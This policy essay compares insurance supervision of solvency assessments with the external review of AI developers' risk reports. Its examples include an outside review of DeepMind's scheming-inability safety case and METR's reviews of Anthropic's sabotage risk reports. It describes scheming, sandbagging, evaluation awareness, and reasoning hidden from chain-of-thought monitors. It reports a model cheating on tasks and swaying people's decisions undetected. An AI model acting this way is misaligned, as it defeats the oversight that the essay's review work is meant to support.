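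Under Article 45 of the European Union's Solvency II directive, a bad own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) does not automatically raise an insurer's capital requirement. Under Article 37, supervisors may impose a capital add-on only in exceptional circumstances, for example when the insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind its capital requirement, or when its governance is too weak to identify its risks. Supervisors must give their reasons and review the add-on at least once a year. These limits probably make it less risky for an insurer to write an honest ORSA.

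In the next year's ORSA, the supervisor can check whether the recovery has been corrected and ask whether the actuaries now read the contracts. Some American insurers make this easier by sending a version that marks every change from the previous year. The 2026 draft of the NAIC's manual mentions this practice, but two trade associations asked the NAIC to delete the reference, arguing that readers would get lost in trivial edits. They may be right, but a reviewer checking whether an insurer has quietly dropped an assumption would still want the marked copy.

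EIOPA's *Revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2026) update its guidance on these steps. They apply from 30 January 2027, and the 2015 guidelines remain in force until then. In its consultation, EIOPA (2025) proposed adding procedures for joint inspections and early intervention, and a general reminder to look for emerging risks.

### What made the review deep

Readers of a public summary could not have seen the reinsurance contract, and every later step of the review depended on it. A careful reader with the insurer's four figures could still have pointed out that the reported surplus of €150 million would disappear if the reinsurers failed to pay more than €150 million of the expected €350 million. The reader could then have asked to see the terms, but the insurer could have declined. Insurers may omit information they have a duty to a counterparty to keep confidential even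 from the solvency report they must publish every year, as long as the supervisor agrees and they disclose the omission.

The contract alone would not have been enough either. A large insurer may have hundreds of contracts, and the actuary knew which one to open first from the comparison with competitors. Repeated contact then let the actuary follow up on each answer. When the insurer replied vaguely about natural catastrophes, the supervisor could still pursue the question because it had a legal right to the document. Its power to require changes gave the insurer a reason to take the finding seriously.

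Established actuarial methods were used at the end, to translate a contract clause into a shortfall of €50 million. An actuary from Missouri's insurance department describes the calculation in a letter among the NAIC's papers. An insurer can simulate thousands of possible years, plot the resulting losses on a curve and read off the loss it should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years. An insurer without such a model can work through perhaps ten scenarios and estimate what each would cost. Actuaries disagree about the details, but both sides in the example would accept that if recoveries are €200 million lower, the insurer has to pay €200 million more.

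A review of AI risk reports that gives an evaluator a single confidential briefing is not much like insurance supervision, though both are confidential. The evaluator gets some of the documents but has no basis for comparison, no second round of questions and no supervisory power.

### What the secrecy rules protect

Under Article 64 of the European Union's directive, a supervisor's current and former staff, and the auditors and experts who act for it, must keep its confidential information secret. They can disclose it only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify the insurer. The directive makes exceptions for criminal cases and, if an insurer goes bankrupt, for civil proceedings. The supervisor can also share the information with certain other authorities, which must then keep it secret.

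The NAIC's model law is stricter in some respects. It exempts ORSA documents from open-records laws and subpoenas, and private litigants cannot use them as evidence. The commissioner can use them in regulatory and legal action but needs the insurer's written consent to publish them. Outside consultants must not keep the information in a permanent database after the review. A consultant's agreement must also provide for the insurer's written consent, which seems to let the insurer block an expert it does not like. A regulator short of AI specialists should be wary of copying that clause, because it would most need outside experts in the cases where a company was likely to object to them.

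The model law justifies secrecy on the grounds that the summary will contain trade secrets and other proprietary information, and that publishing it could put the insurer at a competitive disadvantage. This protects the insurer's business, which is a separate matter from whether secrecy improves the review. The actuary in the example would have understood the flood exclusion equally well if the insurer had published its ORSA. Access and legal powers led to the discovery, and confidentiality made it acceptable to give a public official that access. Insurers may also write more candidly for a single reader, but the example does not depend on this.

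The rules therefore show that some of the underlying documents must stay confidential, but not that a company must withhold its whole assessment or that it cannot both undergo a confidential review and publish a report.

Supervisors keep their files on insurers confidential, but Article 31 of the European Union's directive requires them to publish the general criteria and methods of their reviews, along with aggregate statistics. Outsiders can judge whether the method is sensible, but not whether a supervisor applied it well to a particular insurer. American regulators have arranged to check this through a peer review scheduled for August 2026, in which, according to the NAIC's papers, fellow regulators would evaluate six states' ORSA reviews. They would share the sound practices they identified only with other regulators.

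### Equitable Life

The case of Equitable Life, a British mutual insurer, shows that a supervisor with access to an insurer's confidential information may not use it. Until 1988 the company sold pension policies that guaranteed the rate at which customers could turn their savings into an income. Interest rates fell in the 1990s and the guarantees became expensive. Equitable tried to limit the cost by paying lower final bonuses to customers who used the guarantees. In July 2000 the House of Lords ruled this unlawful, which cost the company about £1.5 billion. Equitable had very little in reserve. It closed to new business that December and cut the value of its customers' savings the following summer.

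Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge who investigated Equitable Life for the Treasury, concluded in 2004 that the company was mainly to blame for its own troubles and that failures of regulation were secondary. For years the company had credited customers with more than its assets could support. Its non-executive directors relied on the actuaries and were poorly equipped to challenge them. Regulators relied on the appointed actuary for an independent professional check, but for much of the 1990s Roy Ranson held that post while also serving as chief executive. Penrose also criticised the regulators' light-touch approach and a solvency test that ignored the final bonuses customers had been led to expect.

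The Parliamentary Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, judged the regulators' conduct more harshly. Her 2008 report, *Equitable Life: a decade of regulatory failure*, made ten findings of maladministration against the Department of Trade and Industry, the Government Actuary's Department and the Financial Services Authority. The regulators had let Ranson hold both posts. Government actuaries had examined the company's annual returns without pursuing the questions those returns should have raised. The regulators had also let the company take credit for a reinsurance treaty that did not justify it.

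The treaty is uncomfortably similar to the invented example. It allowed Equitable to report much smaller reserves for its guarantees than it would otherwise have needed, although the reinsurer was unlikely ever to pay out much. The treaty was further weakened by a side letter that came to light only in 2001, after the company had closed to new business. The regulators had actuaries, legal powers and a right to information, but they lacked the persistence of the invented supervisor, which refused to accept a description in place of the contract.

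Public challenge would probably have helped with part of this. Equitable's regulatory returns were public, and in 1989 two of its actuaries, one of them Ranson, had explained to their profession why the company did not build a large reserve. An outside actuary therefore had enough information to ask how it would pay for a large unexpected cost. Ranson's two posts were no secret either, and objecting to them required no actuarial knowledge. If the regulators had had to answer such objections in public, they would have found it harder to take no action.

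But the returns were public throughout the 1990s and the company still failed, so publication alone was not enough. Reading the returns would not have revealed the side letter. The dispute reached the courts because policyholders complained about their bonuses, and the court could issue a binding ruling. Public doubts can also do damage, because customers who leave an insurer early may take out more than their fair share and leave less for the others.

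One failure is weak evidence of how often supervision works. Equitable closed fifteen years before the ORSA rules took effect, and Solvency II now directly covers several of the weaknesses that Penrose and Abraham described. The public record also overrepresents failures, because a large failure leads to a public inquiry, while secrecy rules hide successes such as a supervisor finding a flood exclusion in time. That secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that supervisors succeed as often as their defenders believe.

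### Where the comparison with AI weakens

AI evaluators have nothing as settled as the actuary's loss curve. Estimates of a one-in-200-year storm also go beyond the historical record, but they start from decades of claims. AI evaluators have no record of catastrophes caused by frontier models from which to estimate a probability. Suppose a reviewer with confidential access found that a developer's filter against biological weapons did not cover a third of its customers. This gap would be equivalent to the flood exclusion and just as important to find. Yet the reviewer could not calculate how much the risk had risen or say which remedy would bring it back to an acceptable level, so the company could accept the finding and still maintain that the risk was "very low".

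Reviewers with access to confidential assessments are therefore likely to disagree more in AI than in insurance. A few people with access can establish that the filter has a gap, but its implications are a matter of judgement, and a single confidential reviewer has less authority to settle them than an actuary has to settle a question about a shortfall. If the developer published the finding without the details that would help an attacker, a wider group of experts could usefully debate the implications.

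Comparisons between companies are also weaker because AI developers use different thresholds and tests. If one company reported a lower risk than another, a supervisor would struggle to tell whether its models were safer or its tests easier. There are also so few frontier developers that they might all share the same mistaken assumption. The small number would, however, let a supervisor read every risk report in full without first sorting companies into classes.

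An AI supervisor would also have different people to protect. Article 27 of the European Union's directive makes the protection of policyholders and beneficiaries the main objective of insurance supervision. These people have a contract with the insurer, and if the supervisor does its job, there will be money to pay them. Capital is a good remedy for a financial loss, but it would do little for the victims of a pathogen built with a model's help, most of whom would never have been the developer's customers. An AI supervisor would have to prevent the harm, and it could not do that by requiring the developer to hold another €50 million.

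People who never chose to deal with an AI developer have a stronger claim to see its evidence than competitors have to see an insurer's business plan. They had no say in the risk and cannot move to another company, as a policyholder sometimes can. But a leak can do more harm in AI. An insurer may lose business to a competitor if a reinsurance contract leaks, but a leaked account of how testers got past an AI developer's safeguards could help someone get past them again.

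## Reviewing a risk report from the published text

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outsiders later reviewed the argument almost entirely from published documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes their method and findings.

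Each of the six worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

This case was easier to review than most. DeepMind had drawn its argument as a diagram, and the reviewers praised the company for being unusually open about the argument's structure and some of its weaknesses. A reviewer of a typical risk report first has to extract the argument from many pages of prose.

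The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They also set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, in order to offset the confirmation bias of a company's own staff. Readers should allow for the reviewers' own bias when weighing the findings.

### Fixing the claim and its scope

A reviewer needs to write down what the company claims, about which system, in what setting and for how long. DeepMind's documents contain more than one version of the claim. According to the diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable", and the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. Someone who saw only the diagram would think DeepMind had ruled out every way a misaligned model might do severe harm.

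The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They probably learned this from the early clarification. If so, they learned from a short exchange with the company that much of the argument depended on oversight.

DeepMind also did not define "severe harm". In a separate paper it had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that when society has not agreed on a threshold, a company has to say what its safety case covers. They drew on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance to set their own threshold of a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

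DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers considered this too informal because the company would spend those months trying to improve abilities, such as planning, that could invalidate the case. Their review appeared in April 2026, about seven months after that period ended.

### Reconstructing the argument

With the claim fixed, the reviewer can set out the premises that support it. DeepMind's argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

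- Requirement: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
- Inability: Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- Conclusion: Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The argument is that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and that at least one of them is absent, so severe harm will not occur. This is logically valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise.

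The requirement premise would take much less work to refute than the inability premise. A critic would need only one realistic route to severe harm that doesn't require exceptional stealth, and can look for one without access to the model. Refuting the inability premise would mean showing that the model has both required abilities, which is hard without testing it. An outsider with little time should therefore start with the requirement premise.

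DeepMind supported the requirement with the further premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. If ordinary supervision stops almost everyone, a model under similar supervision would need to be exceptionally stealthy to get past it. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the premise, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

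As Barrett and colleagues point out, this analogy holds only if three things are true. Ordinary oversight must have prevented severe harm by insiders in the past, companies must watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch employees, and AI systems must resemble humans in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself had raised doubts about the last two, noting, for example, that a model may act faster than people can follow and that companies have an economic incentive to supervise it less.

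DeepMind had already raised 10 of the 20 doubts in the reviewers' detailed list. It had called them important but still expected its case to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. The reviewers insisted that these doubts should affect the conclusion. Anyone reviewing a risk report can make the same check with little effort by listing the caveats and seeing whether the conclusion takes account of them.

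Some of the other findings matter less. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Bloomfield helped to devise, and criticized DeepMind for breaking the conventions of the method's notation. A company that preferred another notation could reasonably ignore several of these points, but the criticism of the oversight premise doesn't depend on the notation.

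### Looking for counterexamples and missing threats

The reviewers tested the oversight premise against two incidents in which people working under ordinary oversight caused great damage without hiding anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

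CrowdStrike is the better of the two examples because its loss met the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount.

DeepMind could also answer that both were accidents, whereas its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. This reply has some force, because controls that miss a mistake might still deter or catch a saboteur. But DeepMind would then have to narrow its premise, which as written covers anything that humans under default oversight might do. It would also need evidence that a company's controls work better against deliberate faults than accidental ones, because a deliberate fault can look just like a mistake.

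The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 on unauthorised positions that a trader had concealed. This case is a closer parallel because the harm came from deliberate deception. Whether it refutes the premise depends on whether the trader counts as one of the most skilled deceivers, and DeepMind did not say how to decide that.

A reviewer should also look for threats that the report leaves out. DeepMind considered three: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers made their own list of ways a model used inside the company might lead to severe harm, and worked out four in detail. Some involved no scheming, because an unreliable model and a careless operator could together cause severe harm. Those threats count against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, but not against the narrower claim in its text, which is about scheming.

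Reviewers of other reports may have no developer's list of threats to compare with their own. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. But threats are easy to think of, and the reviewers used judgement rather than data to rate how plausible theirs were. A missing threat is a good reason to ask the company about it, but it is much weaker evidence than a historical case that contradicts a premise.

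### Checking the cited evidence

Anyone who can get the papers a risk report cites can check whether they support its claims. DeepMind cited two papers for the claim that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The paper by Ngo and colleagues also discusses alignment failures that need no situational awareness, which DeepMind did not mention. Ajeya Cotra's paper supports the idea that a scheming model needs some awareness, but does not establish how much. The reviewers concluded that the literature shows situational awareness to be a matter of degree and relevant to safety, which is a weaker claim than DeepMind's.

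Test results take more skill to judge. For each result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. DeepMind reported eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail a given test as a model that has it. Failing eleven independent tests would then multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by about 86 (1.5 to the power of 11), while failing three would multiply them by only about 3.4.

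The reviewers did not publish such numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model could not do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. For example, a model might be well aware of its situation but fail a task because it handles tools badly. The two members who did this work said the process had sharpened their thinking but that its outputs were "not directly useful". A team short of time could skip the formal weighing and still count the distinct tests.

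A report's results can also undermine its premises. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. DeepMind reported this as evidence on stealth, but it also bears on how much protection human oversight provides.

### Comparing the report with the company's commitments

A developer's safety framework gives the reviewer a standard that the company set for itself. The reviewer has to use the version in force when the report was published. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. DeepMind published its safety case under version 2.0, but the reviewers relied mainly on version 3.0, which they acknowledged was later.

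Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* would not have let an outsider judge whether the safety case met the company's standard, because the company had not set one. That version describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and for illustration only, and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 appeared ten days before the date on the review, and its contents list includes a "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level", so later reviewers may have more to compare.

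Comparing versions can also show whether a commitment has become weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, makes this comparison for DeepMind's safety framework. Version 2.0 gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantially faster AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates", which is much harder for an outsider to check. It also replaces the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

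xAI's February 2025 draft contained a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August the company said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted publications. It also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, which it released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

A company may have good reasons to weaken a written commitment, and its practice may not weaken with it. But neither company explained its changes clearly. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its policy's commitment to pause unilaterally, it published extensive reasons, which critics could then dispute.

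### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

In a study first released in December 2025, SaferAI also scored the frameworks themselves, which twelve companies had published after making commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The study's 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company could score from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion.

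Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked every score for consistency. The team read just over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. It published the reasons with the relevant quotations, so a company or reader can dispute any of the 780 scores.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |
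| Identifying risks | 7% (three companies) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% (Cohere) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% (xAI) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 7% (Cohere) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This is probably the most useful result for a regulator, because a company can hardly call a commitment impractical if a competitor has already made it.

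The vagueness about severe harm in DeepMind's safety case is common. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept, and all scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

These scores measure what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Another company might have careful internal procedures but score badly because its framework is short. SaferAI also assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could earn a high mark for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold was so high that no dangerous model would reach it.

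The rankings also depend on the choice of documents and criteria. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of DeepMind, at 21 per cent to 20, while another public scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this, and it may simply have given good advice, but the scorers were partly assessing their own organisation's work. Anthropic's score is now out of date, because the company has since replaced the policy that SaferAI scored.

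Scoring therefore suits a regulator that wants to know which promises are missing, rather than whether a particular risk report is right.

### Testing the released model

If a company claims that a model cannot do something, an outsider may be able to test that claim on the model. The reviewers commended DeepMind for releasing the tests behind its safety case for others to use, but none of the review steps they list involved running the model.

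Such testing is much better at refuting a claim than at confirming it. If an outsider gets the released model to complete a task that the company says it cannot do, the company has to explain the result. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the outsider may have set up the task badly or the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The outsider also tests the public version, while the company's staff may use one with different tools and fewer restrictions.

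More testing would not remove the problem. The reviewers note that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet a failure probability of around one in a billion. By a standard statistical rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion independent trials under realistic conditions without a failure. Neither outsiders nor DeepMind could run that many. The reviewers conclude that a company also needs other kinds of evidence, such as proof that it controls changes to its models and protects its tests from tampering.

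### What the text could not settle

After four person-months, the reviewers still could not establish several basic facts.

| Question | What DeepMind had published | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the system? | Tests mainly of the model on its own | A description of the tools, memory and monitoring used with it |
| Who uses it inside the company? | The phrase "internal deployment" | A list of teams, tasks and permissions |
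| Did anyone analyse the hazards systematically? | Three informal threat models | A log of hazards and an estimate of the remaining risk, if they exist |
| Did the case inform a decision? | A model card that cites it | A record of the decision, or a plain statement |

The reviewers could not decide how strong the evidence should be without knowing whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google. DeepMind is one research organisation, but across Google the model's users could include any of about 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain products with billions of users.

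The last question affects the whole review. Together, the reviewers suggested 14 purposes DeepMind might have had in publishing, from supporting a release to heading off regulation. They then judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was only a research paper, it is unfair to criticise it for lacking a hazard log. DeepMind could have prevented this problem by adding a sentence that stated the case's purpose.

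DeepMind could answer some of the criticisms by producing a document it chose not to publish, such as a detailed account of its oversight, which it may have. Other criticisms would stand whatever its internal documents contain, such as those about what Ngo's paper says or about counting nine versions of one task as nine separate tests. A careful reviewer should list the two kinds separately, so that the company cannot dismiss the whole review by pointing to unpublished files.

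### How much labour this would take

The DeepMind review covered one argument about one kind of risk. A full risk report contains several such arguments, and several companies write these reports. In the illustrative calculation below, every number except the four person-months is assumed.

- 5 developers × 4 reports a year × 8 arguments per report = 160 arguments a year.
- At 4 person-months each: 640 person-months, or about 53 person-years.
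- At 1 person-month each: 160 person-months, or about 13 person-years.

Fifty-three person-years of work would take the 38 people in the EU AI Office's safety team more than a year. Part-time teams like DeepMind's reviewers would each review four arguments a year, so finishing the work in a year would take 40 teams, or 240 outside experts working one day a week, which is more people than the officials they would replace.

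Four person-months is probably too high an estimate for routine work. Some of the reviewers were new to safety cases and spent time learning the method. Working without access also added time, because the team had to construct things that DeepMind could have supplied, such as a model of the system and an analysis of how harm might occur. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further.

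On their first reading, the six reviewers together noticed many of the problems they eventually found, and the more experienced members noticed more. Later reports from the same company will also often repeat earlier arguments. If each argument took four person-months to review in the first report of the year and one in each of the other three, the total would be 280 person-months, or about 23 person-years.

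A review that followed each point to a conclusion would take more than four person-months. That time covered only one round of criticism, with no testing of the model and no study of the company's reply. The team did not have time to develop some doubts from its first reading, including whether DeepMind was wrong to treat scheming as something a model either can or cannot do.

Time is as much of a constraint as labour. A three-month review of a quarterly report would finish just as the next report came out. By the time the DeepMind review appeared, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

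### Who would do it, and who would pay

The DeepMind review appears to be mostly the work of volunteers. Its authors' affiliations include Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce (2026), which recruits mid-career and senior professionals for eight hours a week over twelve weeks. The Taskforce's advertised projects for early 2026 included "Stress-testing a loss of control safety case", with Henry Papadatos of SaferAI as its expert. Papadatos is also an author of the review, so the review almost certainly came out of that project. Arcadia Impact described the fellowship as "volunteer-based" and, in its advertisement for the summer 2026 cohort, as "unpaid".

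A programme like this can bring in people from other fields, such as engineers who have assured the safety of aircraft or railways. But it depends on a few specialists to guide them, and the same people work on several of these projects. Papadatos also co-wrote SaferAI's scoring of the frameworks and the survey by Ziosi and colleagues. Bloomfield, who supplied the method for the DeepMind review, was the expert for a project on safety review in the summer cohort. If a few of these people took other jobs, much of this work might stop.

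University researchers have the skills to review risk reports but little reason to do so. They gain more from a new result than from finding a weak premise in a company's quarterly report, which will be out of date before a journal can publish the criticism. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists research on alignment safety cases and notes that none of it had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so quickly.

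Raising the money should be easier than finding a payer who does not influence the result. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, the illustration's 53 person-years would cost about $8 million a year, and its 13 person-years about $2 million. If a developer pays, the reviewer may be swayed by the hope of more work. A charitable funder may care far more about one risk than another. A regulator could pay from its own budget, but then it would no longer be getting the expertise for free.

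*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes professional auditors with secure access to unpublished information, partly so that society need not rely entirely on governments for the expertise. These auditors would face the same question of who pays them, but they could check what a company means by "internal deployment" instead of spending weeks trying to infer it from the published text.

### Which reports would go unread

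Volunteers review what interests them, and clear arguments by famous companies are the most rewarding to criticise. The DeepMind reviewers had an explicit argument to work with. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had provided only a quick summary of its safety tests, without details. Such a summary contains too little to support a review lasting four person-months. Companies that explain more therefore invite more criticism, and the DeepMind reviewers worried that publishing their review might discourage companies from sharing safety cases.

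Routine updates would probably get the least scrutiny. The first report on a new kind of danger attracts attention, but readers may miss an important change in the fourth report of the year because the text around it is familiar. Sections on security or company procedures are also likely to have fewer readers than sections on scheming or biological weapons. Smaller developers would get less attention as well. SaferAI covered Cohere, Magic and Naver because it had decided to score every company that had published a framework, but volunteers choosing which companies to review might have skipped them.

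Companies that publish nothing escape this kind of review. When SaferAI scored the frameworks, six companies that had promised them in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published any. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise.

A funder could reduce the gaps by assigning reports to reviewers instead of letting them choose. The DeepMind team's experience suggests this need not be expensive, because experienced people found so much on a first reading. If three such reviewers each spent two weeks on each of the 20 annual reports in the illustration, the work would take 120 person-weeks, or between two and three person-years. They would miss errors that only a longer review could find, but every report would have at least three competent readers.

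## Reviewing a risk report with access to unpublished material

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to leave open some questions that someone inside the company could probably have answered in a few minutes. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports under agreements that let it ask such questions and read unpublished documents. These reviews are the most direct test of the insurance argument, because METR tries to indicate which of its criticisms relied on confidential material.

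METR used much the same method in each review. It picked out the report's main claims and asked whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It called a criticism minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it raised real doubt about a claim but did not overturn the conclusion, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the three reviews it completed between October 2025 and May 2026.

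### The pilot report on sabotage, October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report put the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models at very low but not negligible. METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from 20 August to late October. Anthropic shared the following material with METR.

- The report without redactions
- A draft review of it by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team
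- Sample data from earlier tests of the models' alignment
- The internal evidence for Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions the review would depend on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down certain thoughts. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If training penalises a model for reasoning openly about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it.

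Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reading the company's files might not have exposed this mistake, because Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer until it investigated.

Even with access to unpublished material, METR had to take some important facts on trust. It tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen their employer's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

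Anthropic read the review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood informally that the purpose was to protect confidential information, not to approve the review's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without written reasoning that a monitor could catch. It also thought Anthropic had been too quick to rule out evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a problem for its alignment tests. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues in the meantime, but some of those in the published version were new.

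### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers a similar report on a newer model. Anthropic shared the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, along with a draft of its internal review. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR's review took about three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March.

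The terms gave Anthropic more explicit control than in the pilot. It could redact sensitive information and veto publication, although METR was free to tell people throughout that it was conducting a review. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR rephrased one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how the company had changed its training.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but disagreed with the reasoning on two main points. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might recognise them as artificial and because other tests had found misbehaviour that the assessment missed. On its own tasks, for example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit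 on what the model could do by itself. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop three minor criticisms. One concerned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never notice. Anthropic had said it did not trust the result but had not given the score, which METR wanted. Anthropic then confirmed that the score was low. METR also downgraded a significant criticism about whether training might reward the model for seeking power, after Anthropic gave it more details of an automated scan of the training tasks.

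Other answers revealed new problems. The scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, although a basic check by humans suggested that those tasks were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic's experiments on a test of covert sabotage had methodological flaws, and the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

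Anthropic revised the report and sent METR a new version on 3 March. In response, the updated edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* dropped two significant and six minor criticisms. A careful reader of the public text could have made both significant criticisms. The first was that Anthropic had argued as if misalignment would come mainly from reinforcement learning (training by reward), when earlier stages of training might also cause it. The second was that Anthropic had not clearly specified what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR's two main disagreements remained after the revision. METR expected the published version to be close to the one it had reviewed.

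### The automated research section, May 2026

METR's third review examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be very informative, so the argument relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared an unpublished supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, the survey questions, and details of how it followed up on the answers. METR also used what it learned from the sabotage review. The terms again included a right of veto, and Anthropic made no redactions. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and submitted its final text on 27 April.

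METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Two of METR's objections did not concern the survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, assuming that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, perhaps one comparing how close AI had come to human experts in each field.

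METR also objected that the danger Anthropic described does not require full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, AI could still advance far faster. Ruling out a model that replaces every researcher therefore does not rule out the risk.

METR also criticised the answer options for the survey's most important question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1 per cent. A unanimous result is therefore compatible with a risk far too high to be called "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as less than 1 per cent,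 or letting people write in any figure.

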